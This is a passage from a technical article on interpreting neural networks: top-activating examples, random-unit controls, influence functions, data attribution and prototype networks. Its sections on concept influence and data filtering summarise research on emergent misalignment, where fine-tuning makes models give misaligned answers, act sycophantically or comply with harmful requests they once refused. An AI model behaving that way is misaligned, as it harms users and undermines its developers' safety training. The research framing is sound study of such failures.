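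Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend searching images that resemble the network's training data. They also conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the corpus used to produce it. If a user's photograph comes from a very different source, it makes sense to search a corpus that resembles that source as well.

A simple warning sign is that all of a neuron's top examples come from one source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* checked for this in the Pile, a public text collection assembled from many smaller ones, and found that each neuron's examples came from at least two of them. That makes the illusion less likely, but two is few for such a varied collection. The paper also argues that its neurons are less prone to the illusion because each one promotes a particular next token.

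A better check is to list the top examples from each source separately and compare the lists. In a combined list, one source can fill every place and hide what activates the neuron in the others. If the separate lists show the same pattern, the description of the neuron probably doesn't depend on the source. If they differ, the user should see examples from the source that best matches their input.

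The concepts that a sparse autoencoder finds also vary with the data used to train it, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out. Searching several corpora for top examples does not remove that dependence.

### Random units can have meaningful-looking examples

When the top examples of a neuron clearly have something in common, it is natural to assume that the network learned to detect it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, when the method was still new for large image networks. Instead of ranking images by one neuron's activation, they ranked them by a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer:

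$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in D} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of the layer's activations, $v$ is a list of random weights, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With activations of 2, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8, the mixture's value is 1.0 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the formula gives an ordinary top example for a single neuron.

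Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random mixtures of neurons. They used a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and chose from images that the networks had not trained on. The images for random mixtures looked as meaningful as those for single neurons. For one mixture, all the images showed digits with a straight stroke at the top or a round one at the bottom. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that individual neurons were no better than random mixtures for finding meaning in a layer, but they judged the images' similarity only by eye.

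Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with their overlap score. They took the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. The mixtures were a rotation of the original activations, so they contained the same information, and a later layer could undo the change. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original channels did, a difference that a few top images had not revealed.

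*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that rotation also reduced the number of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but only where an activation function followed. A function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping concepts in separate neurons. Without one, the network can represent concepts equally well as mixtures of neurons. That may be why Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for combinations of BERT's numbers as for single ones. The MLP neurons of a language model do have an activation function, so they are more likely to have individual meanings.

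The networks in these experiments had all been trained, and only the mixtures were random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some had never been trained. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, sometimes including the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input.

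For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B used top examples to describe 100 randomly chosen features, then used its descriptions to do the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that it would rate a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest models did relatively worse.

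Some of the top examples from the random models look convincing only at first. Two features of a model that had never been trained each responded to a word regardless of its meaning. One had three top examples about "trainers", which were people at a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The other had three about "papers", which included both abrasive paper and vehicle documents.

A model doesn't need training to produce such features. Each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers, and random weights can preserve enough of the differences between these lists for an autoencoder to pick out one token. Heap and colleagues tested a version of the trained model that gave each occurrence of a token, such as "trainers", a new random list, and the scores fell almost to chance.

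They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation across its top examples. If all the activation is on one token, $H$ is 0, and if it is spread evenly over eight, $H$ is about 2.08. In the trained models, this number rose in later layers, and some features had both widely spread activations and good descriptions. In the random models, the features that were easy to describe mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

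Heap and colleagues show that a coherent set of examples with a good description is weak evidence that training produced the feature. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and their experiment did not test MLP neurons directly.

The autoencoder itself can also be partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. In one version, the random values determined which texts activated each feature. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders also did about as well when their features were used to edit specific facts in the model (0.73 versus 0.72).

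In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to test whether autoencoders could recover them. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most frequent features.

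The right check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the original random weights aren't available, one can randomise the trained weights, as Heap and colleagues did. The person or model writing the descriptions should not know which examples came from which network. If the untrained copy's examples look as coherent as the trained network's, that coherence is not evidence of learning. Another useful control is to test whether the neuron is easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons from the trained network.

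Top examples that share a single word, especially one with unrelated meanings, are a reason to run these controls. The shared word isn't conclusive evidence, since a trained network can also have neurons that respond to single words.

### Natural examples can't separate things that occur together

Suppose a neuron's top examples all show dogs looking at the camera. The neuron may respond to the eyes, the whole face or the combination. Zimmermann and colleagues give this example, and La Rosa and colleagues raise the same question about a neuron whose top examples show planes in the sky. That neuron may respond to planes in general or only to flying ones.

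Showing more top examples often doesn't reveal which feature the neuron responds to. Suppose it responds to dogs' eyes, and 99 of every 100 photographs with a dog's eye also show the rest of the face. If the top 20 examples are like a random draw from these photographs, the chance that all 20 show the whole face is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In a set of full-face dog portraits, every example would show the whole face, however many the user saw.

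When every example fits two explanations equally well, one has to look for exceptions or make them. With two candidate causes, the most informative test uses all four combinations. For neuron A in the toy network, these give:

| | No grass | Full grass |
|---|---|---|
| No stripes | 0 | 0 |
| Full stripes | 2 | 3 |

Stripes alone are enough to activate the neuron. Grass alone doesn't activate it but adds 1 to the activation when there are full stripes, an effect that testing grass on its own would not reveal. For the dog neuron, the four images would show a face with eyes, a face with the eyes hidden, eyes without a face, and neither.

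Covering part of an image is an easy but crude way to make such exceptions. Zimmermann and colleagues used squares of a fixed size, so a square over a dog's eye might also have hidden part of its face. People also bring assumptions to the task. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right 63% of the time, only a few points below people who had seen nine reference images. A user may therefore assume, simply because the dog is the most noticeable thing in the picture, that a neuron responds to it.

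Text has the same problem, because words that belong to one topic tend to appear together. He et al. give the example of a sparse autoencoder feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to instructions for web development. When a language model wrote new text to fit that description, the feature's activation was zero. Their own system described the feature as responding to code in the programming language Dart, particularly names such as "package:flutter" and "Zone". New text that fitted this description strongly activated the feature. Searching for more text about web development might have turned up more Dart code and made the original description look better. The generated text showed that the description was wrong because it was about web development but contained no Dart.

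## Whether the example taught the neuron

The training photograph that activates a neuron most strongly may have done little to change the neuron's weights during training, even though showing it beside the label "zebra" makes it look like something the network learned from.

### Activation and learning in the toy network

Suppose the toy network is still in training, and only T1, the zebra, has the label "zebra". The network turns its zebra score $s$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, and training reduces the logistic loss

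$$L = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for the zebra and 0 for the other images. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is the error, $p - y$. Neuron A has a weight of 2 in the zebra score, so when A is active, the gradient for its stripe weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p - y) \times 2 \times \text{stripes}$$

When A is inactive, the gradient is zero.

| Training image | Neuron A | Zebra score | Probability | Error | Gradient for stripe weight |
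|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, zebra | 2.5 | 4.7 | 0.991 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| T2, striped truck | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 1.95 |
| T5, striped shirt | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 1.51 |
| T4, horse | 0 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0 |
| T3, tractor in a field | 0 | −1.3 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0 |

Training moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the zebra raises the stripe weight very slightly, while the truck lowers it by 120 times as much. The truck activates A less than the zebra does, but its error is much larger, because the network already classifies the zebra correctly and gives the truck a probability close to 1 of being a zebra.

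This doesn't mean that the truck mattered more over the whole of training, because a gradient measures an image's effect at only one moment. Earlier on, the network might have given both images a probability of 0.5, and their gradients would then have been −0.9 and 1.0, nearly equal in size. The zebra's gradient of −0.016 also doesn't reflect that it is the only image with the label "zebra". If the network were trained without it, every remaining image would push the zebra score down, and the network would never learn to use the label.

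### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to retrain the network without it and compare the two networks. This method, leave-one-out retraining, takes one training run for every example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted an estimate from statistics that requires less computation.

The estimate starts with a trained network whose weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss. Now give one training example $z$ a small amount of extra weight, $\epsilon$. The minimum moves slightly, and because the total gradient must still be zero there, the weights must move by

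$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

To find the effect on some number $\phi$ that the network produces, multiply this by the gradient of $\phi$:

$$I(z, \phi) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

- $\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, as in the last column of the table but for every weight in the network.
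- $\phi$ is whatever one wants to explain, usually the loss on a test input. It could also be a neuron's activation on the user's photograph.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, gives more weight to changes in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the other examples resist those changes less.

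Removing one of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $\phi$ is $-I/n$.

For example, suppose a model's only weight, $\theta$, estimates the average of 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is 3, and $H$ is 1. For the number 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on $\theta$ is 3. Removing it should change $\theta$ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. But the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the actual change is −1.5. The estimate is poor because removing one number in three is a large change. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted change would be 99.9% of the actual one.

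For a large network, the Hessian is hard to work with because it has one entry for every pair of weights. One of the weight matrices in an MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million weights, so the Hessian for this matrix alone would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. K-FAC approximates it with two much smaller tables, which would have about 222 million entries in total. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. K-FAC assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent, which is not quite true. A refinement, EK-FAC, corrects some of the resulting error, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to apply influence functions to large language models. Ignoring the curvature and comparing the two gradients directly takes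 the least computation.

### How accurate the estimates are

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks rarely satisfy this, because developers usually stop training before the weights settle, and the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions. The usual remedies make $H$ invertible but change what the formula estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), the result is closer to the effect of making the finished network do worse on the example while keeping its weights and other outputs near their current values. This differs from the effect of training a network without the example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists starting from the finished network and incomplete training as two large sources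 of error.

An early study, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), found the estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow image networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50. The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the test image and on how strongly training penalised large weights.

Some of the disagreement may come from leave-one-out retraining. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) cites work that attributes much of it to randomness in training. Two networks trained on identical data from different random starting weights will differ, and that difference can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Leave-one-out retraining can also miss the importance of a group of examples. If the toy training set contained two copies of the zebra photograph, removing either copy would change little, but removing both would remove the label.

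In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the relevant training data when researchers already know which data is relevant. They trained GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then filtered out the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or supported a particular fact, and trained again. They kept only the test cases that the model trained on the full data got right and the model trained on the filtered data got wrong. They ranked training sentences by how much more each influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had been filtered out.

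The results varied widely. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, although an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

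Facts were hard to trace to the sentences that stated them. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Filtering out the supporting sentences lowered the model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, on facts that its corpus covered. The model can often give the answer without a sentence that states the fact, even though such a sentence may look like the source. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

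### Dividing a score among the training examples

Representer points avoid the Hessian by dividing an output score into one term for each training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the score for a test input $t$ can take the form

$$\Phi(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, f_i^{\top} f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

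Here $f_i$ and $f_t$ are the activations that enter the last layer for the training example and the test input, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalises large weights in that layer. With logistic loss, $\alpha_i$ is the negative of the example's error divided by $2\lambda n$. A training example therefore contributes a lot only if it resembles the test input and the network still has a sizeable error on it, whereas the example that most strongly activates a neuron need not meet either condition.

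A training example's contribution can be negative. In one case, a network mislabelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes together with other animals, and their labels named the other animal. Negative contributions help show why a network did not give the right answer, which a picture of a typical antelope would not explain.

The formula is exact only if the gradient of the penalised loss with respect to the last layer's weights is zero. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, so its scores can't be divided in this way. For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer that imitates the original outputs. This took less than a minute for a VGG-16 network, and the imitation was almost perfect. They note that the same can be done for a hidden layer with ReLU, which would divide the signal entering a neuron among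 the training examples. But the method treats the activations $f_i$ as fixed, so it leaves out an example's effect on the earlier layers and can't fully establish whether the example formed the neuron.

### Influence on a concept inside the network

Influence functions normally explain a whole output, so they can return training examples that match the wrong part of it. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. Ordinary attribution finds other pencil drawings in the training data, but the character's owner would want to find the pictures of Pikachu. The paper's method instead measures influence on a single concept, in this case Pikachu.

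*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method inside language models, replacing the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a concept's activation, $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$. Here $a(x)$ is one layer's activations and $v$ is a direction representing the concept. If $v$ were 1 for one neuron and 0 for the rest, $f_v$ would be that neuron's activation, and the formula would estimate which training examples raised it. The main experiments used directions for character traits, such as "evil" and sycophancy, not single neurons.

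The derivation also shows what is missing when one ranks examples by activation. Kowal and colleagues simplify the influence formula in three steps:

1. Ignore the curvature, and assume that a change to the weights affects the activations in the same way for every input. What remains is how strongly training on the example pulls the activation along $v$.
2. Estimate this pull by comparing the activation on the training response with the activation on the response that the model would have written itself. They call this score Projection Difference.
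3. Leave out the model's own response. The score is then just the activation on the training example, which they call Vector Filter.

A search for a top example uses the last score. The toy network shows why the second step matters. The difference between the network's output and the label is close to zero for the zebra, but not for the truck. A ranking by activation alone still puts the zebra first because it doesn't take the network's output into account.

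Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 |
| Projection Difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

To compare the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets in which half the responses were normal and half contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, trained again, and had another language model rate the result.

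Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. The two scores that take little compute also often beat influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did much worse on the mathematics data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum contains nothing overtly evil, so it may not activate an "evil" direction much, even if training on it makes the model worse.

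### Tracing a unit to its training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, come closest to the question of what formed a particular unit. They restrict the influence formula to the unit's own weights, $\theta_u$, and replace the test loss with a measure of how well the unit does its job, $g$:

$$I_u(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_u} g^{\top} H_{\theta_u}^{-1} \nabla_{\theta_u} L(z)$$

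For an MLP neuron, $g$ would be its activation on chosen inputs, and $\theta_u$ would be its input and output weights. Chen and colleagues describe this method but did not test it on neurons. Their experiments were on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One kind, the induction head, continues a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, the head makes "Potter" more likely.

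Researchers retrained four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 160 million parameters, through the period in which induction heads form. For the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. During retraining, they either ignored the gradients of the selected samples or inserted extra copies of them. Ignoring the gradients weakened or delayed the induction head, and adding copies made it form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The results were similar for heads that attend to the previous token.

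This is good evidence that the method found training data that mattered. The data included XML files, LaTeX, database entries and meaningless strings that repeated a few letters, rather than text one would choose to illustrate a language skill.

However, no single sample was essential. The head's score kept rising even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period they studied. Models trained without the influential samples eventually reached about the same score as models trained with extra copies of them. The samples mainly changed how quickly the head formed. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also strengthened or weakened the others.

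A language model extracted patterns from the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score by 10–16% across the four model sizes, including from 0.432 to 0.485 for the smallest. The repeated structure evidently mattered more than any particular document. If a top example for such a head were an XML file, we could fairly say that text like it helped form the head, but not that this file did.

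The method estimates only an example's direct effect on the unit's weights. It leaves out how the example changes earlier parts of the network, and so the unit's inputs. It also takes much more computation than a search for top examples, which covers every neuron in one pass. Tracing one head took 11.6 hours on an A100 processor for the smallest Pythia model and 384 hours for OLMo-2-7B. Chen and colleagues also looked at a few sparse autoencoder features. The influential samples for one that responded to mathematical notation were full of LaTeX, but the researchers did not retrain the model to check whether those samples mattered.

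Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, so one can measure the effect of each directly. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) made one training step on each of 200 prompt-response pairs and recorded how it changed 75 sparse autoencoder features and the model's tendency to refuse requests. Many pairs had their largest effect on features they were not meant to change. Leaving such pairs out of the training data improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. Like the gradients in the toy network, though, each measurement describes the model at only one point in training. The simple model that linked features to refusals was also only modestly accurate.

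### When activation is a good enough substitute

Ranking by activation can be adequate for choosing a batch of training data if someone will retrain the model to check the choice. It is most likely to work if the data resemble the behaviour in question and the model did not already behave that way.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B, while being trained on pairs of better and worse responses, began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. A ranking based on the model's activations identified training examples behind the change, and removing them significantly reduced the behaviour. Similarly, Kowal and colleagues found that training Qwen2-7B on all of a public collection of conversations raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest raised it only to 0.8, with no loss in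 the ability to follow instructions.

But examples with equally bad content can have very different effects. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples that a classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The most influential examples also varied from one model to another, so no score based only on an example's content could find them for every model.

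Influence functions are not a reliable alternative either. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* compared probes, activation-based scores, EK-FAC influence functions and ratings by language models, and none of them beat random removal for most behaviours. Removing the 10% of documents that the methods ranked highest did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". Many behaviours may not come from any small set of training examples.

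A high activation does not show that the network learned from the one photograph a user sees. For a ReLU neuron, it does show that the photograph could directly change the neuron's weights at the point in training when the activation was measured, since an inactive neuron's weights have a gradient of zero. The size and direction of the change depend on the error. If the developer saved copies of the network during training, one can calculate the photograph's gradient for the neuron at several of them, which is much better than relying on the final network alone. A stronger test is to remove a whole group of similar photographs and retrain, as Le and colleagues did with faces.

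## Networks built to compare inputs with training examples

An alternative to searching for top examples after training is to design a network that must compare the input with stored pieces of its training data to produce an output. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes such a network, ProtoPNet (short for "prototypical part network"), built to recognise 200 species of bird. Many later designs are variations on it.

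### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one patch of the image.
2. The network also holds ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, which are vectors of the same length. It measures the distance from every patch to every prototype.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score, and keeps only the highest score for each prototype.
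4. A linear layer multiplies these scores by a weight for each species and adds them up. The species with the highest total becomes the label.

If $z_l$ is the vector for patch $l$ and $p_j$ is prototype $j$, the prototype's activation is

$$a_j = \max_l\ \ln\frac{\lVert z_l - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z_l - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. The total for species $c$ is then

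$$s_c = \sum_j w_{jc}\, a_j$$

where $w_{jc}$ is the weight from prototype $j$ to that species. On one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.4 against a prototype of a wing.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, with two penguin species and five prototypes. The prototypes' names are there only to help the reader and are not part of the network.

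| Prototype | Activation | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Adds to emperor | Adds to royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | | **47** | **115** |

The network classifies a new photograph as "royal penguin". If it displays only its most active prototype, the user sees the beak in the new photograph next to the beak of a royal penguin from the training set.

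### The push step

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. Besides penalising wrong labels, the loss includes two terms that arrange the patches around the prototypes:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j \in P_{y_i}}\ \min_l\ \lVert z_{il} - p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j \notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_l\ \lVert z_{il} - p_j\rVert^2$$

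Here $z_{il}$ is patch $l$ of training image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that image's species. Reducing the first term brings at least one patch of each image close to a prototype of its own species, and reducing the second moves the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

At the end of this stage, a prototype is a vector that need not match any real image, so there is nothing to show a user. The second stage, the push, replaces it with the nearest patch from the training images of its species:

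$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j\rVert$$

where $Z_j$ contains every patch of every training image of that species. The prototype now equals the vector of one particular patch, which the network can display.

The third stage adjusts only the weights in the linear layer. The weight between a prototype and its own species starts at 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other species starts at −0.5. Training moves the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

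The push could make the network less accurate. Chen and colleagues proved that if it moves the prototypes only a little, it can't change correct predictions that the network made with a sufficient margin. But this result weakens the claim that the network learned something from the displayed patch. Many images shaped the prototype during the first stage, and the patch is only the one closest to where the prototype ended up. If the push barely affects predictions, using the second-closest patch would probably have worked almost as well.

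### The case for building the comparison in

The best argument for ProtoPNet is that the displayed patch takes part in the decision. The linear layer added exactly 80 to the royal score for the royal beak, so nobody has to estimate the beak's contribution with gradients or relevance propagation. Without that prototype, the royal score would be 35 and the network would output "emperor penguin". Chen and colleagues point out that top examples from an ordinary network "do not participate in the actual model computation", so explanations based on them are not always faithful to the decision.

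With ProtoPNet, we can therefore tell whether the example affected the output, at least for the computation from the prototypes onwards. The convolutional network that produces the patch vectors is still as hard to interpret as any other.

In the original tests, ProtoPNet lost little accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested both on cropped bird photographs, using six convolutional networks. ProtoPNet was more accurate with two of the networks, and its largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, from 81.5% to 78.0%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but tripled the number of prototypes behind each decision.

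### Matches that people don't recognise

ProtoPNet's explanation depends on the user seeing the resemblance that the network measured. But the network compares vectors, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike, or look alike without having similar vectors.

They first made the network match patches that look nothing alike. They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the species label stayed correct. They tried this on 200 photographs, with the five most active prototypes for each. With one convolutional network, they could move the match for at least one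 of the five prototypes to an unrelated place in 99.5% of the photographs, and with another in 93%.

Such changes require a deliberate attack, but the second experiment needed only ordinary JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training images of half the species, chosen at random. When they compressed the test images of the same species, accuracy was 80–82%. On uncompressed test images, which look almost the same to people, it fell to 45–50%. The networks had evidently learned to tell species apart by traces of compression. A user looking at the matching heads and wings would have had no reason to suspect this.

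Both problems can be partly fixed. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success of the first attack from 99.5% to 34% and from 93% to 27%, but also reduced accuracy by about 20 percentage points, to between 56% and 59%. Compressing random images during training reduced accuracy much less. Accuracy was then between 75% and 78% with or without compression, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely.

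The highlighted region can also be wrong. To mark a match, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of pixels. If those pixels lie in two opposite corners, the rectangle covers everything between them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case in which the high scores were on the background but the rectangle also included part of the subject. Even an accurate rectangle shows only which grid cell matched. In the later layers, a cell's receptive field, the area of the photograph that can affect its score, is much larger than the cell itself, so a wing may raise the score when the rectangle marks the head.

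Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines that closely followed the high scores, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge six prototype designs trained on birds, cars and animals. For ProtoPNet, the workers judged that 65.5% of the prototypes marked a relevant part of the subject. But when they saw a prototype next to the patch it had matched in a new image, they judged only 40.4% of the pairs to be similar. The best design, TesNet, scored 95.2% on the first question and 43.0% on the second. A prototype can therefore be clear without showing what the network responded to in the user's image.

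### Whether prototypes help people catch mistakes

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether such explanations help people decide when to trust a prediction. Each study had 50 participants, who saw bird photographs without species names so that they had to rely on the explanations.

In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its prototype matches and said whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were wrong, they would judge about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, in that people tend to believe a prediction when they see an explanation for it.

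In the second task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, well above the 25% expected by chance, and 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, which highlights important regions but shows no training examples.

Those figures come only from photographs that the network classified correctly. On photographs it misclassified, participants' accuracy with GradCAM fell to 26.4%, which is no better than guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet on misclassified photographs, so the 54.5% isn't evidence that prototypes help people catch mistakes. Bird experts might also do better than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

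Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching patch. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's own scores. Davoodi and colleagues criticise this study for using rectangles, asking for fine-grained ratings and hiding the activations, but their own experiment found the same mismatch between people and networks.

Davoodi and colleagues got a much better result when they asked people to predict the network's answer instead of the right answer. Participants saw the ten most active prototypes, each with its species number and its activation relative to the first. With ProtoPNet, participants named the species the network chose 96% of the time. This task mostly requires noticing which species number appears often and near the top, so the result shows that people can follow the final addition, but not that they can tell whether the patches match. The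 researchers also used only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision.

### When the top prototype fits both answers

Even if every match looked convincing, the most active prototype might not justify the decision. Suppose a second penguin photograph gives activations of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, in the table's order. The royal's beak is still the most active prototype, again at 8. But the emperor's beak and neck patch now add 60 and 70 to the emperor score, and the network answers "emperor penguin" by 137 to 115. A user shown only the most active prototype would see the same royal beak for both photographs, even though the network's answers differ.

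Soria and colleagues therefore look for a set of facts that is sufficient for the decision, which they call an abductive latent explanation. "Latent" means that the facts are about the network's internal vectors and scores, not its pixels. If $\mathcal{E}$ is such a set and $c$ is the label, the guarantee is

$$\text{every input that satisfies } \mathcal{E} \text{ receives the label } c$$

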